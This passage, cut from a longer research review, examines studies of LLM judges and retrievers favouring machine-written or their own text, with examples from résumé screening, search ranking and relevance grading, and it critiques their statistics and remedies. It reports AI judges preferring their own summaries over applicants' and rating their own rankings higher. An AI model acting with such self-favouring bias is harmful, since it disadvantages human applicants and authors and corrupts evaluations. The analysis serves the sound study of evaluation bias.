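| Comparison | Selection-rate gap | Adjusted gap as published | Adjusted gap with −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over human | 97.6 | 81.9 | 98.0 |
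| Mistral 7B over human | 57.0 | 28.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over human | 26.1 | 11.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5 | 15.5 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o over Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o over DeepSeek-V3 | −39.1 | −17.9 | −34.6 |

The published tables don't prove that this happened. If it did, the controls made almost no difference to the comparisons with human text, and GPT-4o's apparent drop from 97.6 to 81.9 comes from the conversion. The controls would still explain more than half of DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's preference for their own summaries over Llama's.

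### Word counts and tone as stand-ins for merit

Conditioning on each pair absorbs only what the two summaries have in common, such as the candidate's record. Only the controls can account for any difference in quality between them, although Xu and colleagues write that the conditioning absorbs "all pair-specific quality differences".

Most of the controls come from LIWC, a program that counts categories of words. These include length, the share of long words, the frequency of pronouns, verbs and adjectives, and scores for analytical, confident, authentic and positive language. Two other controls measure how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé: ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning.

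These features are related to quality but can miss much of it. Suppose every machine-written summary names the applicant's degree, no human-written one does, and a judge that ignores authorship picks the summary with the degree nine times in ten. If the controls don't capture whether a summary names the degree, β will be the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20, and the adjusted gap will be 80 points even though the judge has no self-preference.

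The opposite error is also possible. If DeepSeek overrates a formal tone because it writes that way, controlling for tone removes some of the bias the study set out to measure. The drop from 68.5 to 15.5 points therefore shows that measurable features predict much of DeepSeek's preference for its own summaries over Llama's, but not whether those features deserved the weight DeepSeek gave them.

Adjustment also requires pairs in which the two texts have similar features. In the earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues reported word counts for GPT-4o-mini, whose summaries all had between 49 and 79 words. Half of the human summaries had 50 words or fewer, and a quarter had 84 or more. The shortest had 3 words and the longest had 1,216. About three quarters of the human summaries were therefore shorter or longer than almost anything GPT-4o-mini wrote.

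Length is easier to adjust for, because the human summary is sometimes shorter than the machine summary and sometimes longer. The regression can estimate what would happen at equal length by assuming that each extra word has the same effect. Similarity to the rest of the résumé may be harder to adjust for, because the models wrote their summaries from that text, while applicants often wrote about their hopes and personality. If the machine summary is the closer match in nearly every pair, the data contain few pairs in which the two summaries match equally well, and the adjusted gap depends on extending the regression line beyond most of the data.

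GPT-4o poses a further difficulty because it picked the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, too few to show how each of more than a dozen features affects its choices. Its adjusted gap is also sensitive to which features the regression includes. The earlier version used a somewhat different set and reported an adjusted gap of 88 points from the same selection rate.

### Thirty labelled pairs per comparison

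To measure quality more directly, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Three people worked on each of six comparisons. Three of the comparisons were between a model and human writers, and the other three were between two models. Each person judged 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written what. They rated clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then chose the better summary.

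The annotators and the judges had different tasks. Annotators could open the original résumé, and their instructions defined the better summary as the one that "more effectively represents the original resume". The judges did not see the résumé and had to choose the stronger candidate. Annotators might therefore prefer a modest, accurate summary that the judges would reject, so some disagreements between people and models may have nothing to do with authorship.

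GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B picked their own summaries over the applicant's human-written one, even when people preferred the applicant's. The earlier version reported a quality-conditioned gap of 100% for all three, while acknowledging the small sample. But a judge that always picks its own output has a gap of 100% under any labels, even random ones, as long as each side is labelled better at least once. The paper doesn't report how often people preferred the human summary, which is the important figure.

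The full set of choices is more informative. Suppose people would prefer the applicant's summary in 10% of the 2,245 pairs, or about 225. GPT-4o picked the human summary in only 27 pairs, so it must have disagreed with people on at least 198 of those 225. Its quality-conditioned gap would be at least 88 points, while its excess win rate would be only about 9 points. Mistaken labels could produce part of that gap. Even so, GPT-4o could be close to impartial only if people almost never prefer applicants' own summaries.

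In comparisons between models, the human labels showed no significant self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B had an estimated gap of 12.9 points against GPT-4o, with a 95% interval from −21.9 to 47.3. An interval about this wide is expected with 30 pairs. If each model wins 15 of them and the judge is right about half the time, the standard error is √(0.25/15 + 0.25/15), or 18 points.

The interval excludes a preference as extreme as the large models showed against human text, and a bias of more than 22 points against Llama's own summaries. But it is compatible with impartiality, with the regression's estimate of −3.4 points, and with a gap of 45 points, which is large enough to worry an employer. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 360 labelled pairs. The regression found small but significant gaps of 12.0 and 15.5 points for DeepSeek, and samples of 30 are too small to confirm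 or refute gaps of that size.

The earlier version reported almost the same estimate for Llama against GPT-4o, 12.9 points, but with an interval of 12.4 to 13.4, and reported the result as significant. Thirty pairs are too few to support an interval that narrow, so the revised interval is the better one to cite.

### Same candidate, same quality?

Xu and colleagues treat the two versions of a résumé as equivalent in substance because they describe the same candidate. The candidate's qualifications are the same, but the summaries state different parts of them, and the judge sees only the summaries.

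A rewritten text can also claim things that the original doesn't support. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open models rewrite real résumés to suit job postings, then checked every sentence against the original. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained unsupported material. Replacing or removing this material undid nearly all of the improvement in how well the résumés appeared to match the postings. Tailoring a résumé to a posting invites more embellishment than writing a general summary does, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a rewrite preserves the facts.

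The revised paper by Xu and colleagues partly addresses the problem with an additional check. The models polished the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep every claim, add no skills or achievements, and keep the length about the same. The preference for machine text weakened but didn't disappear.

| Judge | Gap, new summary | Gap, polished summary | Adjusted gap, new summary | Adjusted gap, polished summary |
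|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 3.5 |

This comparison is better evidence of a preference for style, because extra facts can no longer explain most of the gap. GPT-4o still picked its own version in about 90% of pairs. However, the comparison doesn't hold quality constant, since GPT-4o was prompted to write a "clearer and more polished" summary.

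Also, not every model kept to the facts. One applicant claimed to be "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction and contribute to company success". GPT-4o kept this almost word for word, but Llama 3.3 70B changed it to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction and driving company success", which makes an intention sound like an achievement.

Differences of this kind might explain a reversal in the comparisons between models. GPT-4o's gap against Llama 3.3 70B was 45.0 points in its own favour with new summaries, but −49.6 with polished ones. Llama's gap against GPT-4o rose from 1.6 to 60.4, and DeepSeek's from 27.7 to 52.4. With polished summaries, all three judges, including GPT-4o itself, preferred the other models' summaries to GPT-4o's. A fixed preference for its own writing can't explain GPT-4o's 95-point swing against the same rival. GPT-4o's lighter editing may be why its summaries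 lost, though a few sample texts can't establish that.

The reversal also suggests that the regression did not isolate a stable bias. GPT-4o's adjusted gap against Llama went from 4.9 to −25.2 points, and an estimate of a stable bias should not depend so heavily on whether the models wrote new summaries or edited old ones.

### Four interviews for ten résumés

To see how the preference might affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. They drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge then chose four of the ten entries, in order of preference. A judge with no preference for either kind of summary would choose two of each on average. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each combination of occupation and judge.

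Averaged across the three judges, the advantage for machine-written entries ranged from 23% to 60% by occupation. It was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automotive work and agriculture. The paper again uses "more likely" for these figures, though its chart shows that they are differences between two percentages. If those percentages are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point advantage means that machine-written entries took 3.2 of the four places, four times the 0.8 that went to the other entries. A 23-point advantage means about 2.5 places against 1.5.

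The advantage is much smaller than the 95 to 98 points that the same three judges showed in pairs. Each pool had five machine-written entries, so a judge that always ranked machine text first could have filled all four places with it. The judges probably chose some human-written summaries because the candidates now differed, and a human summary of a strong career can beat a machine summary of a weak one. The shortlists are therefore a better guide than the pairs to what happens when qualifications vary.

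The experiment still differs from real hiring. The judge read only summaries, had to find the best fit for a role that the prompt never described, and saw every candidate twice. The simulation also had no applicants who used a different model from the employer's, so it can't support the advice that applicants should find out which model will screen them. With GPT-4o as the screener, an applicant might do better with a summary by DeepSeek than with one by GPT-4o.

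### Two remedies

The first remedy instructs the judge, in its prompt, to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés. The second takes a majority vote of the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which showed little preference for their own summaries. Xu and colleagues chose both remedies with self-recognition in mind. The figures are adjusted gaps relative to human text.

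| Judge | Before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction had a large effect on Llama and a modest one on DeepSeek, whose gap fell by 17%. In a short version published in October 2025, Xu and colleagues claimed reductions of over 60%, but only some of these results show reductions that large. The instruction may have made judges ignore authorship, but it may also have changed what they looked for or led them to mark down anything that sounded machine-written.

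The majority vote's apparently greater effect is about what random voters would produce. If the two small models tossed coins, they would outvote the main judge only when both coins went against it, which happens in a quarter of pairs. If the judge picks its own summary at rate w, the panel would do so at rate 0.75w + 0.25(1 − w), which exactly halves the selection-rate gap. GPT-4o's gap would drop from 97.6 to 48.8 points. On the scale of the published adjusted figures, where β is about half the log-odds, that is roughly 26 points, close to the 23 to 30 that the real panels achieved.

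A coin toss is as likely to overturn a correct verdict as a wrong one. An employer who used such a panel would reject fewer human-written summaries, but the panel would overturn a quarter of the main judge's correct choices as well as a quarter of its mistakes. To find out whether either remedy makes judges fairer, researchers would have to check the changed verdicts against human labels, using far more than 30 pairs per comparison.

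## Rankers and search systems that meet machine-written text

People mostly read the top of a list of search results, so a test for favouritism in a ranker must account for position. Both criteria apply to ranked lists if "picked" means "placed near the top" and "better" means "relevant to the query".

### Two measures for one ranked list

Search researchers commonly give place i a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so first place counts 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, fourth 0.43 and fifth 0.39. A source's share of the total weight in the top places is then equivalent to a selection rate. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* subtracts the machine-written share of the weight in the top five places from the human-written share. The gap ranges from −1, if machine text fills all five places, to 1, if human text does, and is zero under statistical parity. The comparison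 of simulated hiring shortlists also used shares, but counted all four places equally.

The equivalent of the quality-conditioned gap for rankers uses only relevant passages. Each source's score is the sum of the weights of the positions its relevant passages occupy, divided by the highest sum they could have had. This is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard search score, calculated as if every passage from the other source were irrelevant. Equal opportunity requires the two sources to have the same average score.

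Suppose a ranker orders five human-written passages and a machine-written rewrite of each. Only one human passage and its rewrite answer the query.

| Place | Weight | Source | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Human | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Machine | Yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | Machine | No |
| 4 | 0.43 | Machine | No |
| 5 | 0.39 | Machine | No |
| 6–10 | 0 | Four human, one machine | No |

Human text has 34% of the total weight (1.00 of 2.95) and machine text has 66%, so the selection-rate gap is −0.32 and the ranker seems to favour machine text. When only the relevant human passage and its machine rewrite are compared, they score 1.00 and 0.63, a gap of +0.37 in favour of human text. The measures disagree because the selection rate also counts the irrelevant machine passages in places three to five.

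A single query can't establish bias, since one of two equally relevant passages has to come first. Over many queries, a ranker that ignores authorship should put the original passage first about half the time and its machine rewrite first the other half. Pairing every passage with a rewrite also gives both sources the same number of relevant passages, much like a base rate of one half, so the selection-rate and quality-conditioned criteria no longer conflict. This works only if rewriting leaves relevance unchanged.

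### Source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues started this line of research with *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had Llama 2 rewrite all 5,183 scientific abstracts in SciFact and all 109,739 Wikipedia passages in NQ320K. Each rewrite kept the relevance label of its original. Neural retrievers, which convert queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare them, tended to rank the rewrites above the originals. Re-rankers, the slower models that reorder a retriever's first results, favoured the rewrites even more strongly. Dai and colleagues called this preference source bias.

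When Dai and colleagues searched the human-written and machine-rewritten versions of NQ320K separately, the retriever ANCE put a relevant passage first for 50.6% of questions with human text and 49.3% with machine text, so the rewrites were not generally easier to find. If a retriever adds a bonus to every machine-written passage, the bonus cancels out when all the passages are machine-written and affects the order only when the two versions are searched together.

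ANCE preferred passages written by a different model, Llama 2, so source bias is a preference for machine-written text in general rather than strict self-preference.

### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* investigates where the preference comes from by comparing the selection-rate gaps of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets of paired human and machine passages. Five of the retrievers were trained on relevance labels, such as those in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Five were general-purpose models for comparing texts, and three were trained without relevance labels.

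The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. Results for the other retrievers varied. BCE, a general-purpose model, gave human text 82% of the weighted top places on a dataset of climate claims. Contriever, which was trained without labels, favoured human text on seven datasets and machine text on the other seven.

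The researchers then trained the three unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO. The table shows human text's share of the weighted top five places, averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Retriever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 51% | 47% |
| E5 | 49% | 45% |
| SimCSE | 58% | 46% |

Training on MS MARCO shifted retrievers toward machine text in 34 of the 42 combinations, although the paper describes the shift as consistent. In the other eight, the retriever already favoured machine text, and training weakened that preference. After training, 38 of the 42 combinations favoured machine text. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to move retrievers toward a moderate preference for machine text, whether they start below or above that level.

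The preference for rewrites is stronger than it appears from human text's 45% to 47% share of the weight. Even a retriever that always placed each rewrite directly above its original would give human text 36%, because the originals would take second and fourth place. If the two versions always appear next to each other, the averages in the table mean the rewrite comes first in 60% to 70% of pairs.

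The proposed explanation is that retrievers favour machine text because they learn to rank a style higher that it shares with the relevant passages in their training data. Those passages are more predictable to a language model than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from their originals in the same two ways.

To test this, the researchers varied the irrelevant passages used in training. The average gap was −0.023 when people had marked these passages as relevant to other queries, which probably made them similar in style to the relevant ones. Adding irrelevant passages from the wider collection widened the gap to −0.097, and using only passages from the wider collection widened it to −0.109. But the passages from the wider collection were also chosen to be hard to tell from relevant ones, so the experiment changed more than style. The paper therefore calls relevance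 training a plausible contributor to source bias and not its only cause.

The researchers also computed the average difference between the embeddings of machine and human passages, and removed that component from every passage's embedding. ANCE's average gap on five datasets fell from −0.093 to −0.009, while four other retrievers kept between 48% and 67% of theirs. This is a useful remedy but weak evidence about the cause, since removing what distinguishes the two sources should reduce a preference whatever its cause.

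### Changing only the training data

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used the relevance-conditioned measure on SciFact and NQ320K. They took four retrievers trained without human relevance labels and compared the effects of further training on MS MARCO, on each collection's human-written passages, and on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages.

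The published percentages are twice what the printed formula gives, apparently because they use the average of the two scores as the denominator instead of the sum. A simpler measure is how often the top passage was human-written, among cases where the retriever put a relevant passage first. These are the shares for NQ320K, where 50% means no preference.

| Retriever | Before training | MS MARCO | Human NQ320K passages | Rewritten NQ320K passages |
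|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 55% | 44% | 74% | 38% |
| E5 | 63% | 46% | 61% | 49% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | 26% | 52% | 62% | 54% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | 27% | 49% | 58% | 49% |

The last two columns are the best evidence in either study that training data affects the preference. The retrievers started from the same state, and only the wording of the training passages differed. Human text had a lower share after training on rewrites for all four retrievers, and also on SciFact. Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which retrievers trained on machine-written text increasingly favour it.

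The evidence on training with MS MARCO is weaker. Xion and Nejdl report that it consistently shifted rankings toward machine text, but both AugTriever models shifted toward human text on NQ320K, as did E5 on SciFact. The training also made three of the four retrievers less accurate. E5 put a relevant passage first for 53% of NQ320K questions before training and 24% afterwards. The exception was Contriever, which they tested using a publicly available trained version. It became more accurate on both collections, and human text's share fell from 55% to 44% on both, so its result is the most credible.

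*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes source bias to retrievers ranking predictable text higher, but Xion and Nejdl found that their retrievers ranked the more predictable version of a passage higher only about half the time.

### Is a rewrite equally relevant?

Both studies assume that a rewrite is exactly as relevant as its original. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked similar rewrites by a newer Llama model. They read 200 random pairs from each of eight datasets and confirmed that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

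However, a passage can keep its general meaning and still become more or less relevant to a query. In two of the datasets used to test the 13 retrievers, one on finance and one on fact-checking, the machine versions are about a fifth shorter. Shortening might remove the detail needed to answer a query, or make it more prominent. A retriever that ranks the versions according to such differences is working correctly.

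Differences in relevance would have to be large to explain the whole preference. Suppose a retriever always puts the more relevant version first and picks at random when the two are equal. For it to put rewrites first in 66% of pairs, roughly SimCSE's rate after training, rewrites would have to be more relevant in, say, 40% of pairs and less relevant in only 8%. Relevance also can't explain why human text took 74% of Contriever's correct first places after one kind of training and 38% after another, since the test passages were the same.

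Rewriting also changes which words a passage shares with the query. This matters most for older methods such as BM25, which score a passage by the query words it contains. Huang and colleagues tested four such methods with human-written queries and with versions rephrased by GPT-4. The methods favoured human passages for the human queries and machine passages for the rephrased ones. They were matching words, so a test with only human queries would have wrongly suggested a fixed preference for human text.

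### Language models as judges of relevance

Language models also replace the people who assess search results. The model grades how relevant each passage is to a query, and these grades determine the score of each ranking. The model might favour machine-written passages, or it might favour rankings produced by language models, whoever wrote the passages.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested for both preferences in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, using queries from the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade relevance.

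One test for a preference for machine-written text used 1,000 pairs of query and passage at each of four human relevance grades. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The human grades are the same for both sets, so the comparison is conditioned on relevance. The rewrites received slightly lower grades overall, so the judge showed no sign of favouring text by a closely related model. Rewriting could still have hidden a small preference if it made the passages slightly less relevant.

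Balog and colleagues also had RankT5, a re-ranker built on a language model, score both versions. Most scores barely changed, and increases were about as common as decreases. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, reported strong source bias in re-rankers.

Balog and colleagues compared the judges' scores for the rankings with scores based on human grades. The difference between the two is equivalent to an excess win rate. These results are for the 2019 queries.

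| Ranking | Score by people | Score by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Pairwise comparisons by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Passages sorted by human grade | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

The judge placed both language-model rankings above the one sorted by human grade, and Balog and colleagues conclude that judges have a significant bias toward rankers based on language models. But the judge raised BM25's score just as much, and BM25 uses no language model. The same happened with the 2020 queries, where BM25 gained 0.236 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking 0.234. (BM25 had more room to improve, so equal gains don't rule out a preference.)

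The ranking sorted by human grade is also an awkward standard because it is scored with the same grades, so any mistake by the assessors counts in its favour. A second group of people would disagree with some of the grades and probably score the ranking lower too, so part of its drop may be ordinary disagreement between people.

A narrower comparison provides better evidence of favouritism. Gemini 1.5 Flash and an older Google model, FLAN-UL2, ranked passages by the same pairwise method. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored Flash's ranking significantly higher than FLAN-UL2's in both years, while human grades showed no significant difference between the two.

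### When the judge is also the ranker

A ranking is a judge's own output if the judge produced it, even though other people wrote the passages. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight re-rankers as judges of the results from all eight and from BM25 alone. The re-rankers tended to score their own results highest, followed by those of re-rankers from the same family.

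Some of this follows from the method itself. In one version, a passage counts as relevant if the re-ranker's score for it reaches a threshold. The re-ranker also sorts passages by that score, so its own list always places relevant passages above irrelevant ones. By this measure, its order would be perfect even if it assigned scores at random.

Human grades are an imperfect reference here too. On the 2019 queries, assessors had graded only 81% to 85% of the top-ten passages from Rank1, a family of re-rankers that reason before scoring, compared with at least 95% for the other re-rankers. Meng and colleagues suspect that many of the ungraded passages were relevant. If so, Rank1's human-based scores are too low, and a judge that scored it correctly would seem to favour it.

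*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the circularity of using a language model to judge systems that may contain a similar evaluator. It used 60 systems submitted to a 2024 TREC evaluation, with UMBRELA, which prompts a GPT model to grade relevance, as the judge. On the original results, UMBRELA and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. One system, which had a language-model evaluator built into it, scored 0.81 according to UMBRELA and 0.63 according to the human assessors.

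Dietz and colleagues then sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades. This improved the systems' scores by human standards, so UMBRELA is a useful ranker. But after the sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades. The two sets of grades ranked 18% of system pairs in opposite order, and about 28% of pairs among the top 20 systems.

The disagreements about order are stronger evidence of circularity than the high scores, since a lenient judge would raise every system's score without changing the order. But circularity may not explain the whole increase. Sorting all the results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and any judge will make more mistakes when systems are closer in quality. Having an unrelated model judge the re-sorted results would show how much of the increase comes from UMBRELA scoring its own work.

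Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model for evaluation, or taking a majority vote of several models, excluding any related to the system under test. Both precautions require developers to disclose which models their systems use.

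## What a remaining gap says about its cause

If a judge picks its own answers more often than their quality warrants, and neither ordinary error nor faulty labels can explain it, then something about those answers affects its choices, but not necessarily their authorship. A judge's own answers also use words the judge finds predictable, follow habits from its training, and usually reach conclusions it agrees with. Both criteria use only the source, the quality label and the choice, so GPT-4's wins and losses in Chatbot Arena would look the same whichever of these features affected its choices.

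Experiments can separate the possible causes because each one makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own text | The preference fades when the judge can't tell which text is its own |
| The judge likes predictable text | Another model's text does equally well if it is equally predictable |
| The judge shares a style or training data with other models | Those models benefit too, and the preference fades when both texts have the same style |
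| The judge reacts to a stated author | The same text gets a different score under a different label |

The stand-in answers that Roytburg and colleagues used can't establish the cause of a remaining gap, because a judge's own answer is usually more predictable to it than a stand-in answer is.

### Recognition and preference rise together

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarized 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by a person or another model and asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.75 on recognition and 0.91 on preference.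 The other two models were close to 0.5 on recognition.

Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and GPT-4 differs from the other two in many ways besides recognition. Panickssery and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. The training changes recognition within each model, so general differences between strong and weak models can't explain the result. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail.

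| Training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Identify its own summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Identify its own summary, XSUM | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Identify the longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Identify the summary with more vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Preference rose with recognition, even when the model was trained on one news collection and tested on the other. Llama 2 followed this pattern less closely. After training on CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score on that collection was 0.59, but its preference score was still 0.50.

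The last two rows are controls. Panickssery and colleagues observe that they fall on the same line as the rest, and take this as a sign that the training procedure didn't create the link. But the training could also have created it. A model trained to pick the longer summary probably keeps picking it whatever the question is, which would move both scores together, and a model trained to pick its own summary may do the same. The two prompts are nearly identical apart from the question, and both require the answer "1" or "2". After training on two XSUM examples, GPT-3.5's recognition on that collection had risen only from 0.54 to 0.63, but the correlation between its two answers on individual pairs had risen from 0.41 to 0.69.

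Panickssery and colleagues also considered the reverse explanation, that models recognize their summaries because those summaries are better. Judges did not generally prefer the trained models' new summaries to the original ones, so training had not improved the writing. But a model that cannot recognize its own text could still guess that it wrote the better one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models behaved similarly, choosing the answer that seemed best regardless of its origin.

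*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar habit. Ten models read 1,000 texts, 100 by each model, and picked each text's author from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For texts of around 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. Some models' written reasoning associated the two families with high quality. A GPT model with this habit would identify texts it rated highly as its own, so its recognition and preference scores would rise together without either causing the other.

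A model may still process its own text differently even if it can't name the author. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that the internal activity of 13 out of 25 open models distinguished their own messages from others. Editing a few components of that activity removed recognition in seven of the models and modes tested. Making the same edit in a judge would test the recognition hypothesis better than further training, since it would leave the texts and the question unchanged.

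### Equally predictable texts

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges like familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and every judge measured assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers.

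Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within these groups, four of the six open models they tested as judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs written by other models. At the same difference in perplexity, every judge except Dolly and StableLM chose its own answers about as often as it chose other models' answers. A judge that favoured its own text because it recognized that text as its own should have chosen it more often even at the same difference in perplexity.

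The result fits the familiarity explanation, but it doesn't cover GPT-4, which had by far the largest quality-conditioned gap, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities. Of the four judges that treated their own and other texts alike, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had substantial gaps to explain. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on their answers, so Wataoka and colleagues couldn't compare how these models treated their own and other texts.

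Perplexity could also be a proxy for other qualities. Predictable answers may be more fluent or more conventional, and a judge might value those qualities more than people do. To show that predictability itself matters, a study would have to change it while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models' outputs were less uncertain when they read their own text than another model's, even when every model was told to write as a pirate. Familiarity therefore doesn't come only from the usual chatbot tone.

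### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, slightly changed the judge's own answer and measured the effect on both recognition and preference. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Mahbub and Feng kept pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The results for four of their nine judges follow.

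| Judge | Recognition, before | Recognition, after | Right when own answer was wrong, before | Right when own answer was wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

All four judges became less likely to pick their own wrong answers after the answers were altered. Worse writing doesn't seem to be the reason, because thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions and showed no detectable preference. The judges were also much more sensitive to the changes when the altered answer was their own than when they compared answers by two other models.

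Mahbub and Feng conclude that the effect works mainly through recognition. Mistral's results fit this poorly, because its accuracy improved the most even though it already hardly ever recognized its own answers and its recognition fell by only about one percentage point. A synonym the judge wouldn't have chosen also makes the answer less predictable to that particular judge, so the familiarity explanation predicts the same result. The experiment shows that wording matters but can't separate the two explanations.

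In a second experiment, the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words, which should have removed the preference if style were the only cause. Instead, judges recognized their own answers more often and also picked their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with when it had no stylistic difference to go on, which is the repeated-mistake problem again.

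They also tested style against agreement by pairing each model's chosen option with the other model's explanation. The three larger judges accepted the rival's correct option more often when it came with an explanation they had written. Both style and agreement therefore seem to matter, although the larger models may simply have explained the correct option better.

### Shared style and shared training

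Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". In the attractive style, the excess win rate of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5-72B's excess win rate fell from 2.0 points to 1.2.

Only the first of these changes is large enough to be convincing with 500 pairs, and part of it may not be due to bias. Even an impartial judge has a positive excess if it writes badly and sometimes makes mistakes. If DeepSeek's rewriting narrowed the quality difference between the 8B and 70B models, that part of the excess would shrink even if the judge's preferences stayed the same.

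Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models had excess win rates of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions, which had different training. Shared data could make the two models write more alike, judge more alike, or both. Either effect would reduce the apparent self-preference, so the experiment links the gap to training but doesn't show which effect was responsible.

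The family biases described earlier also suggest a cause broader than self-recognition. If a judge favours a related model's answers without seeing any of its own, correct self-recognition can't be the reason, though the judge might mistake the related model's writing for its own.

### Changing only the label

An experimenter can change the stated author of a text without changing a word of it. The effect of the label is then

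P(Y′ = 1 | this text, "yours") − P(Y′ = 1 | this text, "another model's").

Both terms use the same text, so quality, style, predictability and true authorship cannot cause the difference, and the experiment needs no quality labels. The selection-rate and quality-conditioned gaps compare different texts, and adjusting for quality removes only one of the differences between them. A style experiment uses similar logic but changes the text, so it needs outside judges or readers to check that quality stayed the same.

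Chae and colleagues tested the judges with and without labels. The first column of figures below shows, for the test without labels, each judge's average score for its own selections of story elements minus its average score for the others. The other two columns show how much each label changed the judge's scores relative to the unlabelled test. All figures are points on a seven-point scale.

| Judge | Own minus others, no labels | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled as another model's |
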